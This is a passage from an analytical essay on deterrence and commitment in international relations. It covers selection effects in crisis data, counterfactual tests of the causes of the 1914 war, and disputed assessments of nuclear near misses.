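The success of a threat is often hard to define. In the Munich crisis of 1938, Britain and France signaled that they might fight if Hitler attacked Czechoslovakia, then pressed the Czechs to give up territory. Fearon notes that an imminent attack was both deterred and bought off. Governments in a crisis are usually bargaining over terms, so a threat that doesn't prevent all concessions may still reduce them. A study that records only "war" or "no war" will miss this effect.

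Huth and Russett left the Cuban missile crisis out of their 58 cases because they were studying attempts to prevent the use of force, and the Soviets had deployed missiles, not used force. Lebow and Stein remark that it was a case of deterrence from Moscow's side, since one purpose of the missiles was to prevent an American invasion of Cuba.

### A thousand disputes

A small table illustrates the problem with 1,000 hypothetical disputes between rival states. In 500 of them, the defender has made a firm commitment to resist, and 50 of these become crises and 25 become wars. Of the 500 without a firm commitment, 300 become crises and 60 become wars. The last row assumes instead that firm commitments deter only half the challenges.

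| | Disputes | Crises | Wars | Wars per crisis | Wars per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | 500 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 5% |
| No firm commitment | 500 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 12% |
| Firm commitment, weaker deterrent | 500 | 250 | 125 | 50% | 25% |

A historian who saw only the crises in the first two rows would conclude that firm commitments are dangerous, because they more than double the share of crises that end in war. Someone who saw all the disputes would conclude the opposite. In the last row, however, firm commitments look worse on both measures. The historian would see the same rates in both cases, 50% against 20%, so correcting for selection can overturn the lesson or confirm it.

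The rate of war per dispute is the share of disputes that become crises multiplied by the share of crises that become wars. With these numbers, firm commitments lead to fewer wars if fewer than 120 of the 500 disputes become crises, since half of those crises become wars and there are 60 wars without firm commitments. We can't find out whether fewer than 120 do by studying only crises.

The last row also keeps the chance that a crisis ends in war fixed at 50%, which Fearon's argument gives reason to doubt. If a weaker commitment deters fewer challengers, many of the additional challengers should be opportunists who back down, so the share of crises that end in war should fall. That share would stay high if the commitment itself made crises harder to settle, for example by leaving the defender unable to offer a compromise. People who warn about lock-in have this effect in mind, so their claim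 needs evidence about how commitments affect bargaining as well as a count of wars.

Even the complete table might mislead, because governments don't make commitments at random. If they protect the most threatened countries, the 500 disputes with a commitment might have led to 100 wars without one. The commitments would then have prevented 75 wars, rather than the 35 that a simple comparison of the two groups suggests. If governments instead make commitments where war is unlikely, the same disputes might have led to only 20 wars without them, and the commitments would have caused five.

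### Finding the missing cases

Correcting a real sample starts with defining the population before looking at how the cases ended. "Disputes between the great powers over the Balkans from 1900 to 1914" is a better definition than "crises like July 1914", because one could list those disputes without knowing which of them led to war. The July 1914 crisis is memorable in large part because war followed.

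The population can also be too wide. Achen and Snidal use the example of a study finding that a shared superpower ally lowers the chance of war between two states by 10%. If half the pairs in the sample never had hostile intentions, the whole effect comes from the other half, where it must be 20%. Achen and Snidal infer that irrelevant pairs make deterrence look weaker than it is. That holds when the irrelevant pairs are spread evenly across both sides of the comparison, but governments seldom promise to defend a country that nobody threatens, so harmless cases tend to fall in the group without commitments. Adding 1,000 harmless disputes to that group in the table above would lower its rate of war from 12% to 4%, below the 5% for firm commitments, and reverse the result.

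The next step is to add crises that ended peacefully. In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, a formally Turkish territory that it had administered for thirty years. Serbia demanded compensation, and Russia supported it. Austria-Hungary prepared to invade Serbia, Germany demanded a plain yes or no from the Russian government, and in March 1909 Russia and then Serbia gave in. Much of this happened again in 1914, including Austria-Hungary's threat to Serbia and Germany's support for it.

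The Balkan crises of 1912–1913 supply more cases. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum to leave northern Albania, and Serbia withdrew. Huth and Russett count that crisis as a success for deterrence. Lebow and Stein call it compellence, making someone undo a step already taken. Also in 1913, Romania threatened Bulgaria, Russia spoke up for Bulgaria, and Romania did not attack then. A fair list must also include that summer's failure of deterrence, when Bulgaria attacked Greece and Serbia although both had made clear they would fight.

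By July 1914, Austria-Hungary had twice made Serbia give way by threatening force. This doesn't show that such threats were safe, because the peaceful crises are a selected sample too. Austria-Hungary chose to annex Bosnia when Russia was likely to back down, since Russia was still recovering from defeat by Japan and from revolution at home, and France was unwilling to help.

Earlier crises can also make later ones more dangerous. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, predicted that threats work less well between states that have already faced each other in a crisis. The first crisis shows that both states will run risks over something they care about, so a state that starts a second one already expects resistance. Russia's humiliation in 1909 also gave it a reason not to yield again. Counting 1909 as a peaceful outcome and 1914 as a separate war may therefore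 make the 1909 threat look more successful than it was.

Disputes that never became crises are much harder to collect. The two teams agreed that one method is to follow the same pair of rivals year by year, so that quiet years count as observations too. A researcher could then check whether challenges became rarer after one of the rivals signed an alliance. Researchers can also search archives for occasions when a government discussed a challenge and decided against it. Fearon recommends tracing "the choices that make cases of nothing into cases of something".

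If the list of disputes remains incomplete, a historian can still work out how many would have to be missing to change the conclusion. Suppose the historian knows of 25 wars that followed firm commitments and 60 that followed no such commitment, but not how many disputes lay behind them. Firm commitments have the lower rate of war if there were more than five disputes with a commitment for every twelve without one. For the 125 wars in the last row of the table, they have the lower rate only if there were more than twice as many disputes with commitments as without. Readers can then judge whether these ratios are plausible.

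Some gaps in the record will remain whatever method a researcher uses. A year without a crisis may mean that a commitment deterred an attack or that nobody wanted to attack. Governments rarely record temptations they dismissed at once, and an official who did want war may have had good reason not to write it down. Researchers should identify the years that fit either explanation and report their results under both. Nuclear crises pose a further problem because a large enough war might leave nobody to record it.

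### What the larger samples show

Fearon tested the selection argument on the 58 crises. If challengers weigh the likely resistance beforehand, then once a crisis has begun, threats should fail more often when they come from defenders who looked more likely to fight in advance. This held for defenders who were allied with the threatened state or geographically close to it. Arms deliveries also fit the prediction, since defenders who had supplied arms were less likely to fight and their threats were more likely to succeed. Trade did not fit, because defenders who traded heavily with the threatened state were more likely to fight, yet their threats also worked more often.

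The result for alliances matters most to the debate about commitment, but it is ambiguous by itself. Threats in support of an ally may fail more often because alliances screen out halfhearted challengers, or because alliances make crises harder to settle. The result for geography supports the screening explanation, since being nearby does not commit a defender to anything. But neighbors may differ from distant defenders in other ways, which is hard to check with a sample of 58 crises.

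Military strength raises a similar question. In 19 of the crises, the balance of forces that the two sides could mobilize within a few months favored the defender more than the sample average. The defender's threat succeeded in 16 of those 19 crises and in 18 of the other 39. The obvious explanation is that strong defenders frighten challengers, but Fearon suggests that weak challengers also take care to choose issues that the stronger state may not think worth a fight. Guatemala's threats against Belize in 1975 and 1977, which Britain resisted, are examples. If so, some of the success attributed to the defender's strength is due to the challengers' caution in choosing these crises.

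Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalyzed the same 58 crises with a statistical model in which the attacker anticipates what the defender will do. They too found that an alliance made the defender more likely to fight, but that attackers were also more willing to attack when the defender had an alliance, which they suggested was due to a selection effect. Their model matched 93% of the outcomes, though this is less impressive given that they fitted its 21 coefficients to those same 58 crises. They would have liked to include the earlier decision to make a threat, but lacked the data.

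Other researchers start from wars. Early commitments might lead to disaster through preemption, in which a state attacks because it believes the other side is about to. Rigid mobilization plans make this worse if whoever moves first gains a large advantage. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted preemptive wars in 1995 and, according to a Carnegie Council essay, found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay argues that such wars are rare because governments can seldom tell whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or defensive.

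A wider definition gives a much larger number. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examines 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars and estimates that 19% to 33% were preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. The share was 15% to 18% before 1900 and 30% to 39% after 1945. Much of the gap between three wars and 23 must come from preventive wars, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Those wars often result from the commitment problem, so someone who cites the larger figure as evidence against binding commitments may be counting wars that a binding commitment could have prevented.

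Reiter counts three wars that began when two frightened armies raced to strike first, which is good evidence that wars don't usually begin this way. We can't use the count to judge how dangerous such a race is, because it leaves out the crises in which both sides feared an attack and held back. Three wars would be alarming if both sides had feared an attack in only six crises, but not if they had in three hundred. The count is also small enough for a single judgment to matter, since it would fall to two if Germany's war in 1914 was preventive.

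### Whether public threats bind leaders

Fearon's argument requires a large enough penalty for backing down. In the example of the hundred governments, a leader who backed down lost 20. If the loss were 10, an opportunist would expect to gain 2 by challenging even a firmly committed protector, and all hundred would challenge again. In Fearon's account, the penalty comes mainly from the leader's own public, which punishes a leader who makes a threat and then retreats. Political scientists call this an audience cost. It would also turn a public threat into a commitment, since a threat doesn't bind a leader who can retreat without penalty.

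Historical evidence of audience costs is thin. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One of its explanations is that leaders avoid committing themselves plainly because they think it unwise.

That caution may itself hide the punishment for empty threats, as an article from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests. Leaders who expect to be punished for an empty threat will make few of them. Suppose 90 leaders out of 100 would lose office over an exposed bluff and the other ten would survive one. If only those ten ever bluff, a historian who looks up every exposed bluff will find that no leader lost office over one, even though fear of losing office kept the other 90 from bluffing.

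This reply defends the theory a little too easily, because an absence of punished leaders no longer counts for or against it. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher, not the leader, decides who backs down. *Is There a Trump Effect* reports a survey experiment from the American presidential transition of 2016. Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for going back on a threat. But both Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty by explaining that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. The survey measured disapproval of a hypothetical retreat, not whether a leader would lose office over a real one.

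Voters have no obvious reason to care about consistency for its own sake. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* presents a formal model in which they don't, yet their best strategy is still to punish any leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they should also punish a leader for backing down instead of going to war depends on how bad the war would be and on what the country already has. The public in this model can therefore discourage leaders from starting crises they don't mean to see through, as well as push them to escalate.

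In the 58 crises, Signorino and Tarar found that democratic defenders were more likely to fight for the state they had promised to protect, as one would expect if voters punish retreat. But democratic challengers were more likely to leave things as they were, which seems to be evidence against that explanation. Signorino and Tarar suggest that voters may punish a leader both for failing to defend a friend and for starting a fight.

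These studies suggest that a public threat binds a leader much less tightly than throwing away the steering wheel binds a driver in the game of Chicken. Leaders probably face some penalty for retreating, but they can lower it with a good explanation or avoid it by keeping the concession secret, as Kennedy did with the missiles in Turkey.

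## Testing whether commitment caused the war of 1914

Anyone who blames the First World War on rigid commitments is claiming that without them the war would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some earlier fact had been different. Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that a researcher can test the cause of a single event only by finding similar real cases in which the supposed cause was absent, or by imagining the same case without it. Writers on 1914 mostly use the second method, often without acknowledging it.

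Some historians object to using counterfactuals. E. H. Carr thought they were entertaining parlour games but too speculative and self-serving to explain anything. He had a point, since a writer who blames the generals for the war can easily imagine that peace would have lasted without them. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) sets out rules that make such convenient stories harder to tell. A writer has to say exactly what changes, keep the change small, check that it fits the other facts, trace its consequences, and ask whether war would have started some other way.

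### From the ultimatum to the war

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. In early July Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum.

To mobilize, a government called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by rail. Some armies could then wait there. On 29 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that Russia's troops could stand ready for weeks without crossing the border. Germany's army could not wait, because it had planned for a war against France and Russia at once. Under the Schlieffen Plan, most of the army would go west and defeat France while Russia was still slowly mobilizing, and would then turn east. Each day that Germany waited while Russia mobilized left less time to defeat France first. Mobilizing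 meant attacking for Germany, so if Russia ordered a general mobilization, Germany had to decide within days whether to attack.

| Date | Step | What governments could still undo |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands | The demands, at some cost in prestige |
| 24–25 July | Russia decides on military preparations short of mobilization | The preparations, which Russia hoped to keep secret |
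| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | The invasion, which its army could not begin for two weeks |
| 29 July | Russia announces a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary; the tsar approves a general one, then cancels it that evening | All the mobilizations so far |
| 30 July | The tsar orders general mobilization after all | The order, if Russia stopped before Germany reacted |
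| 31 July | Germany gives Russia twelve hours to stop | Russia's mobilization, but only by a public retreat |
| 1 August | Germany mobilizes and declares war on Russia; France mobilizes | Perhaps the war in the west |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany | Nothing in time to matter |

### Changing one thing

"Without the war plans there would have been no war" is too vague to test. Levy asks which war the writer means and how long it would have been averted. Austria-Hungary wanted a local war with Serbia for reasons unrelated to Berlin's railway timetables. The outcome to test is therefore the continental war that followed, or Britain's entry into it. A peace that lasted through August 1914 would also be a much smaller achievement than one that lasted until 1918.

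The hypothetical change must be specified just as precisely. Levy points out that if the assassin had missed the archduke but killed his wife, Austria-Hungary might have reacted very differently than if nobody had attacked the couple.

A good counterfactual also changes as little of history as possible. The archduke's survival is an excellent example, because the plot nearly failed and was more likely to fail than succeed. But removing the assassination tests the importance of the assassination, not of commitments. Fearon discusses a related difficulty called the problem of Cleopatra's nose. Pascal suggested that if her nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and the history of the world would have been different. Perhaps there would then have been no First World War, but nobody would call her nose a cause of it. One of Fearon's solutions is to require that a cause also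 made the outcome substantially more likely. Cleopatra's nose doesn't meet this requirement, because even with her nose as it was, a war in 1914 was only one of countless possible futures.

There are several ways to remove a commitment from July 1914, and some change much more of history than others. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera imagined Europe without what he called the cult of the offensive, the widespread belief among generals and politicians that striking first brought enormous advantages. This is a very large change, because such beliefs develop over decades and whatever prevented them would have altered much else.

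We could also change the German plan. Until 1913 the German General Staff kept a second plan up to date, for sending most of the army east against Russia. If it had continued to do so, Germany could have fought Russia without attacking France. But the staff dropped the eastern plan because it no longer expected France to stay out of a war with Russia, so we would have to change that expectation too. By Levy's rule, restoring an option that leaders rejected as not worthwhile is not a small change.

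The smallest change to history would be to let the tsar's 29 July cancellation of general mobilization stand for another three days. He had already chosen to cancel it once, and Levy considers options that leaders nearly took to be among the best material for counterfactuals.

### Checking what else would change

Fearon borrows the term "cotenability" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A hypothetical change is cotenable if the other facts the argument relies on could still have been true after it. To object to a counterfactual, a critic has to argue that the change would have brought other changes that would have affected the outcome. That the change could never have happened is not an objection.

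Scott Sagan, another political scientist, made this kind of objection to Van Evera. Offensive plans allowed the great powers to protect their allies. If Germany could only defend its own border, it could do little for Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia, and France could do little for Russia in a war with Germany. A Europe of purely defensive armies might have had fewer chain reactions but more small wars, and a great power could have lost its main ally in some of them. When Van Evera imagines a peaceful 1914, he assumes that leaders would have stopped believing in attack but that everything else would have stayed the same, including the alliances that the attacks were meant to protect.

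The tsar's delay can do better on this test, depending on why he delays. If he waits because Germany has promised to restrain Austria-Hungary, the promise mostly explains the peace. If he simply trusts the kaiser's telegrams for a few more days, hardly anything else has to change, but Russia's secret preparations would have continued, and so would the German generals' demands for a response.

### Tracing the consequences

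A counterfactual also needs a chain of steps from the change to the outcome, and the chain should be short. Levy notes that the probability of a detailed outcome is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. A plausible story is therefore often much less probable than it feels. For example, we might think that a three-day delay would have kept the peace if Germany put off its own mobilization (80%), Austria-Hungary then agreed to negotiate (50%), Russia accepted the terms (60%) and the settlement survived the autumn (80%). No step is unlikely given the ones before it, but the probability of all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 19%. There may have been other routes to peace, which would raise the probability of peace overall.

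Each step should rest on a general principle that has support elsewhere. Van Evera's steps mostly assume that leaders would have acted sensibly if they had held different beliefs. Fearon quotes a similar argument from Jervis, who wrote that the powers might have held back if they had known the war would last four punishing years. The principle that leaders avoid wars they expect to be ruinous is reasonable, but it is a bad fit for Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff and one of the most important people in the crisis. In 1905 he predicted that a war with France would be long and exhausting. On 28 July 1914 he wrote of a war that would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe", but he still pressed for military action.

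### Whether war would have come another way

Richard Ned Lebow argues that the war would almost certainly not have happened if the archduke had lived. He thinks that by 1917 the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany to give up the Schlieffen Plan for a more defensive strategy, which would have made a later war less likely too. Levy finds this forecast so plausible that he thinks German leaders would have shared it, which would have given them every reason to fight before it came true. He uses the term "redirecting counterfactual" for an event that returns history to its original course. McGeorge Bundy, a national security adviser to President Kennedy, made the same point about the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965, which helped to set off the American escalation in Vietnam. He compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would soon come along if you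 missed one.

The length of the period matters a great deal here. If the chance of a crisis that ended in general war was 30% in each year from 1914 to 1917, the chance of war within three years would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With a 10% chance each year, it would be 27%. People who know that the war happened are likely to choose the higher figure, because events tend to seem more predictable after they have happened.

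The historian Paul Schroeder instead asked what would have had to be different for Europe to avoid the war, and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. Lebow reached the opposite conclusion. Levy advises testing such rival counterfactuals directly against each other, because a single one nearly always sounds convincing by itself.

Accounts of July 1914 differ on what a longer delay by the tsar would have achieved. If mobilization timetables left too little time for diplomacy, three more days might have saved the peace. If leaders were knowingly gambling, the delay might have helped or only postponed the gamble. If Germany wanted a war, it would have found another occasion.

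### War by timetable

One account of the war's outbreak takes its name from the historian A. J. P. Taylor's book *War by Timetable* (1969). According to this account, the governments were moving toward a settlement when their military plans led them into war.

About a week before Russia's general mobilization in July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, predicted that a Russian mobilization would leave no time to talk, because Germany would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Germany that mediation could bring Austria-Hungary every possible satisfaction. At three o'clock the next morning, Bethmann demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution and refused to be dragged "into a world conflagration". On 31 July Grey went further in a telegram, saying that if Germany made a reasonable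 proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. According to the Italian historian Luigi Albertini, Grey had probably not drafted that telegram when Berlin learned that Russia was mobilizing.

Van Evera's counterfactual explains how the plans could have had this effect. If leaders had understood the strength of the defense, none of them would have needed to hurry. Armies could have mobilized to man their own trenches instead of crossing a border, and governments could have mobilized against one neighbor without alarming the rest. The Russian generals had no good way to mobilize against only one neighbor. They told the tsar that a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary would disrupt a later general one, which gave him a reason to choose the general one.

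The best evidence for this reading is an exchange on the afternoon of 1 August, which comes very close to the smoking gun described earlier. The kaiser had just signed the mobilization order when a report arrived that Britain would keep France neutral. Delighted, he called for an immediate halt to the deployment in the west. According to the diary of an admiral who was present, Moltke replied that this was impossible, because the army would fall into disarray and patrols had already entered Luxembourg.

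The incident is weaker evidence than it looks. The kaiser halted the advance into Luxembourg anyway, and released it that night only when he learned that Britain had made no such offer. Tuchman's own book reports that the head of the army's railway division later wrote a book to prove that he could have turned most of the armies east. The argument also took place after Germany had decided on war with Russia, so it can help explain why the war spread west but not why it began.

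Even so, Germany's attack in the west mattered a great deal. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, Trachtenberg thinks Britain would probably have stayed out if Germany had not invaded France or Belgium, and notes that the British prime minister told the Germans so at the last minute. A rigid plan may therefore have turned an eastern war into a world war without causing the eastern war. This claim is narrower than Taylor's and easier to defend.

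If Taylor and Van Evera are right, 1914 strongly supports a warning against rigid commitments. The remedy would be plans that governments can pause, reverse or carry out in part, and more time to talk. This lesson appealed to strategists who feared an accidental nuclear war. The historian Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the exchange, traces the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow partly to Thomas Schelling's worry about miscalculations like those of 1914 and 1962.

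### A risk that leaders accepted

Trachtenberg doubts that the timetables surprised anyone. The logic of the Schlieffen Plan was common knowledge among the governments of 1914. Bethmann's prediction about a Russian mobilization supports Trachtenberg's view as well as it supports the timetable reading, because it shows that Bethmann saw the danger a week in advance.

The Russians also understood the danger. On 24 and 25 July their government decided on preparations that would let the army mobilize faster later on, and tried to keep them secret. Trachtenberg takes the secrecy as a sign that Russian leaders knew the preparations were dangerous. A Russian military document from 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 30 July France urged Russia to say it was slowing its preparations but to continue them. Governments whose main aim was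 to stop the crisis from escalating would hardly have behaved like this.

Jervis and colleagues give most of their attention to German policy, but Trachtenberg's best argument concerns the negotiations. He largely accepts the timetable reading's claim that Russia's general mobilization cut them short. But he denies that a peaceful political process was running by itself until the soldiers interrupted it. The military steps that made a settlement impossible had also made governments want one. Germany had supported a local war against Serbia because it thought Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann changed course only when he learned, on 29 July, that Russia was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary.

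This makes the tsar's delay harder to judge. Three quiet days would have given Grey and Bethmann more time, but might also have persuaded Berlin and Vienna that Russia was bluffing after all. It is also unclear what Russia would have accepted. On 27 July Sazonov spoke of building "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, but at about the same time he told his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg is astonished at how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement.

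Trachtenberg's account weakens the warning against rigid commitments. If leaders knew what mobilization meant and used the danger to put pressure on each other, flexible plans might have led them to take more risks or removed their reason to compromise. Commitment can still be dangerous, because people who know the odds can still end up in conflict, as the parties in the worked example with the 60% demands sometimes do. But warning leaders about a danger they have already weighed is unlikely to change what they do.

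### A war that Germany chose

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had deliberately started the war. Nearly all historians later abandoned his claim that German leaders had decided on war at a meeting in December 1912. Trachtenberg also checked some of Fischer's footnotes. Fischer quoted Bethmann as saying on 30 July that Russia did not want war and had been forced to mobilize, which seemed to concede that Russia's general mobilization was no reason to fight. But Bethmann was talking about the partial mobilization, since Berlin had not yet heard of the general one, and he was summarizing Russia's explanation, which he did not fully share. Schuker defends Fischer's work more broadly and finds most of his readings of the documents convincing.

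Copeland offers a stronger version that drops Fischer's claim that the German elite wanted a war to escape trouble at home. He asks how each government ranked the possible outcomes. The table compares the ranking he attributes to Germany with the one he thinks Trachtenberg's argument implies.

| Germany's preference | Implied by Trachtenberg | According to Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Local war in the Balkans | Continental war with its ally |
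| Second | Negotiated peace | Local war in the Balkans |
| Third | No change | Negotiated peace |
| Fourth | Continental war with its ally | No change |
| Worst | Continental war without its ally | Continental war without its ally |

In the middle column, Germany is playing Chicken and would rather back down than go to war. In the right-hand column, it prefers war, provided that Austria-Hungary fights alongside it. Political scientists call this second case deadlock, because no settlement on offer is better for Germany than fighting.

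Copeland argues that only deadlock can explain two puzzles. The first is that Germany held Austria-Hungary back during the Balkan crisis of 1912–1913, when Austria-Hungary and Russia kept forces ready on their common border for months, but pushed it forward in July 1914. According to Copeland, German leaders had wanted to complete their military preparations first, and by 1914 they were ready. The second is that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, although it did not expect to fight the Russian army for weeks. Its ultimatum had threatened only mobilization, and Bethmann kept the planned declaration from every military leader except Moltke. When the others protested, he told them that international law required it, which was an odd reason to give when Germany was about to invade neutral Belgium. Copeland thinks that Germany really wanted to prevent Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching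 an agreement.

Trachtenberg has answers to some of this. In February 1913 Bethmann warned Austria-Hungary that Russia could hardly stand by during an attack on Serbia, which suggests that he knew in 1914 that a local war would spread. But in 1913 he was trying to hold Austria-Hungary back, so he had a reason to stress the danger. A source from 5 July 1914 records German leaders agreeing that Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Bethmann's telegram of 30 July also fits Copeland's account badly. Copeland and Schuker see the German delays of those days as largely a way to put the blame on Russia, but the telegram privately demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a settlement, which risked producing one.

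Copeland also cites Moltke's outburst on 1 August. After refusing to halt the army, Moltke added that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. Copeland takes this as proof that Moltke was afraid of peace, but it could also have been the sarcasm of an exhausted man whose plan was falling apart. The same diary entry contains the best quotation for the timetable reading and one of the best for the preventive-war reading, which is a good reason not to rely on either half alone. Copeland's other direct evidence is a German official's remark that Berlin's only fear was a Russian climbdown. A neutral diplomat relayed that remark, and the British ambassador published it in his memoirs.

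Bethmann said in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Trachtenberg agrees, but argues that French leaders thought the same way. On 30 July the second-ranking general in the French army wrote that France would never find a better occasion. Copeland replies that wanting an unavoidable war to come at a good moment is different from choosing war over peace. He says French and Russian leaders had every reason to wait, because Russia would be much stronger by 1917.

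If Copeland is right, 1914 is an example of the commitment problem, because no promise made in 1914 could bind Russia in 1917. An enforceable limit on the railways Russia was building toward the German frontier might have reduced Germany's fear. Copeland's ranking doesn't include that outcome because nobody could offer such a limit. Following advice to keep options open would have made things worse, because Germany feared Russia's open options.

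Schuker's view fits this lesson less well than Copeland's, although Jervis and colleagues present the two as closely aligned. Schuker says that German leaders had no intelligence suggesting a rearmed Russia would turn hostile, and that worst-case thinking dominated their decisions. If their fear did not depend on anything Russia did, more credible promises might not have calmed them. Jervis, however, thinks the German fears look reasonable, and the case for a greater ability to commit depends on his being right.

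### Comparing the readings

Fearon says that to decide which of two causes mattered more, we need two counterfactuals, each with one cause present and the other absent. For 1914, we would have to imagine a Germany that had the Schlieffen Plan but did not want a general war, and a Germany that wanted the war but had a flexible plan.

The crisis of 1912–1913 comes close to a real case of Germany having the Schlieffen Plan without wanting war, at least on Copeland's account, and it ended peacefully. This counts against the view that the timetables were enough to cause a war. But Russia did not order a general mobilization in that crisis, so nothing set the German timetable in motion. We can only imagine the opposite case, in which Germany wanted to fight Russia but did not have the Schlieffen Plan. It could have fought with an eastern plan, and the war might then have stayed in the east. The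 wish for war may therefore have caused the war, and the plan may have made it larger.

Most readers will not be certain which account is right, which makes 1914 much weaker evidence for a general claim, such as that rigid commitments are a leading cause of wars between great powers. The probabilities in the next table are illustrative. The second column gives the chance that each account would be correct for a war like this if the general claim were true, and the third column gives the chance if it were false. The last column assumes that the reader initially gave the claim a 50% chance.

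| Reading | If the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War by timetable | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
| Accepted risk | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Preventive war | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 25% |

A reader who is sure of the timetable reading can use 1914 as fairly strong evidence for the claim. A reader who considers the three readings equally likely has to average the last column, which gives 48%. That is slightly below the starting point, a likelihood ratio of about 0.92, so for this reader 1914 does not support the claim, even though it is the most famous example of disaster through rigid commitment.

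| Belief in timetable, accepted risk, preventive war | Overall likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 4 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 2.4 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.5 |
| One third each | 0.92 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.71 |

With these numbers, and the remaining belief split evenly among the other readings, the case supports the claim only for readers who give the timetable reading a probability above about 38%. Raising the ratio for a war certainly caused by timetables from 4 to 10 would hardly help. With small adjustments so that each column still adds up to 1, an equal split among all the readings would give a ratio of about 1.

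The table treats the readings as mutually exclusive, but they can overlap. A fourth row could combine a German decision to fight with a rigid plan that spread the war west, and its ratio might well be above 1. This combined reading would support only the claim that rigid plans can make wars larger.

Historians are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Jervis quotes a reviewer who complained in 1929 that four fair-minded authors had used the same materials and failed to agree, and Jervis expects such disagreement to continue forever.

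The readings also imply conflicting advice, which supports Jervis's remark that scholars can't tell the leaders of 1914 what they should have done. On the timetable reading, the tsar should have waited. On the preventive-war reading, he should have offered Germany a guarantee, which he had no means of giving. On Trachtenberg's account, the powers should have discussed terms much earlier, but they had little interest in terms until war was close.

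An earlier British warning comes closest to satisfying everyone. Albertini regretted that Grey had not acted six or seven days sooner. A warning on 24 July would have left time for talks before anyone mobilized. It would have made a gamble on a local war look worse to German leaders, and even if they wanted a continental war, they would have had to reckon with Britain from the start. Grey could have added his later condition, that Britain would abandon Russia and France if they refused a reasonable offer, to stop them from feeling free to do as they liked.

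Such a warning would itself have been an early and public commitment. It would also have required changing the minds of Grey and most of his cabinet colleagues, who opposed joining a continental war until Germany threatened Belgium.

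## Judging how close the nuclear near misses came

Historians of the First World War ask what could have prevented it, while those studying the nuclear near misses ask what could have turned an incident into a war. Unal (2022) notes that specialists disagree about what counts as a near miss and about whether some of the most famous cases were close at all.

### Two lists and two conclusions

The best-known list of near misses is in *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. It describes thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that the world has been lucky. Four happened during the Cuban missile crisis or in the weeks after it. The rest include false alarms in American and Soviet warning systems, the Soviet coup of 1991, and two confrontations between India and Pakistan.

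Lewis and colleagues set out to study cases in which somebody considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They exclude accidents with the weapons themselves. They also exclude the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they think both sides escalated as a hedge, not by mistake. Some of their thirteen cases fit these criteria poorly. In October 1973, in the first days of a war with its Arab neighbors, Israel's defense minister reportedly asked for preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Nobody had misperceived anything, and the proposal went no further. British bomber crews sat ready for takeoff on 27 October 1962, but this was a deliberate precaution, and the prime minister took care to keep the preparations out of sight.

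In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais examined a longer list, of 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and reached the opposite conclusion. He rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful. He rejected the view that the world survived by luck.

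The length of a list affects how dangerous the average entry looks. If three of thirteen incidents came very close, that is 23%. Adding 36 remote ones lowers the share to 6%, but the three are no less dangerous. The purpose of a list matters too. Lewis and colleagues say they chose their cases to study the role of prudent judgment, so, unsurprisingly, prudent judgment averted disaster in many of them.

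Both studies credit human prudence for the outcome. Lewis and colleagues call the outcome lucky because the prudent person was often disobeying a rule, while Tertrais sees the same prudence as a reason for confidence. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the next person would be as careful, which counting incidents can't settle.

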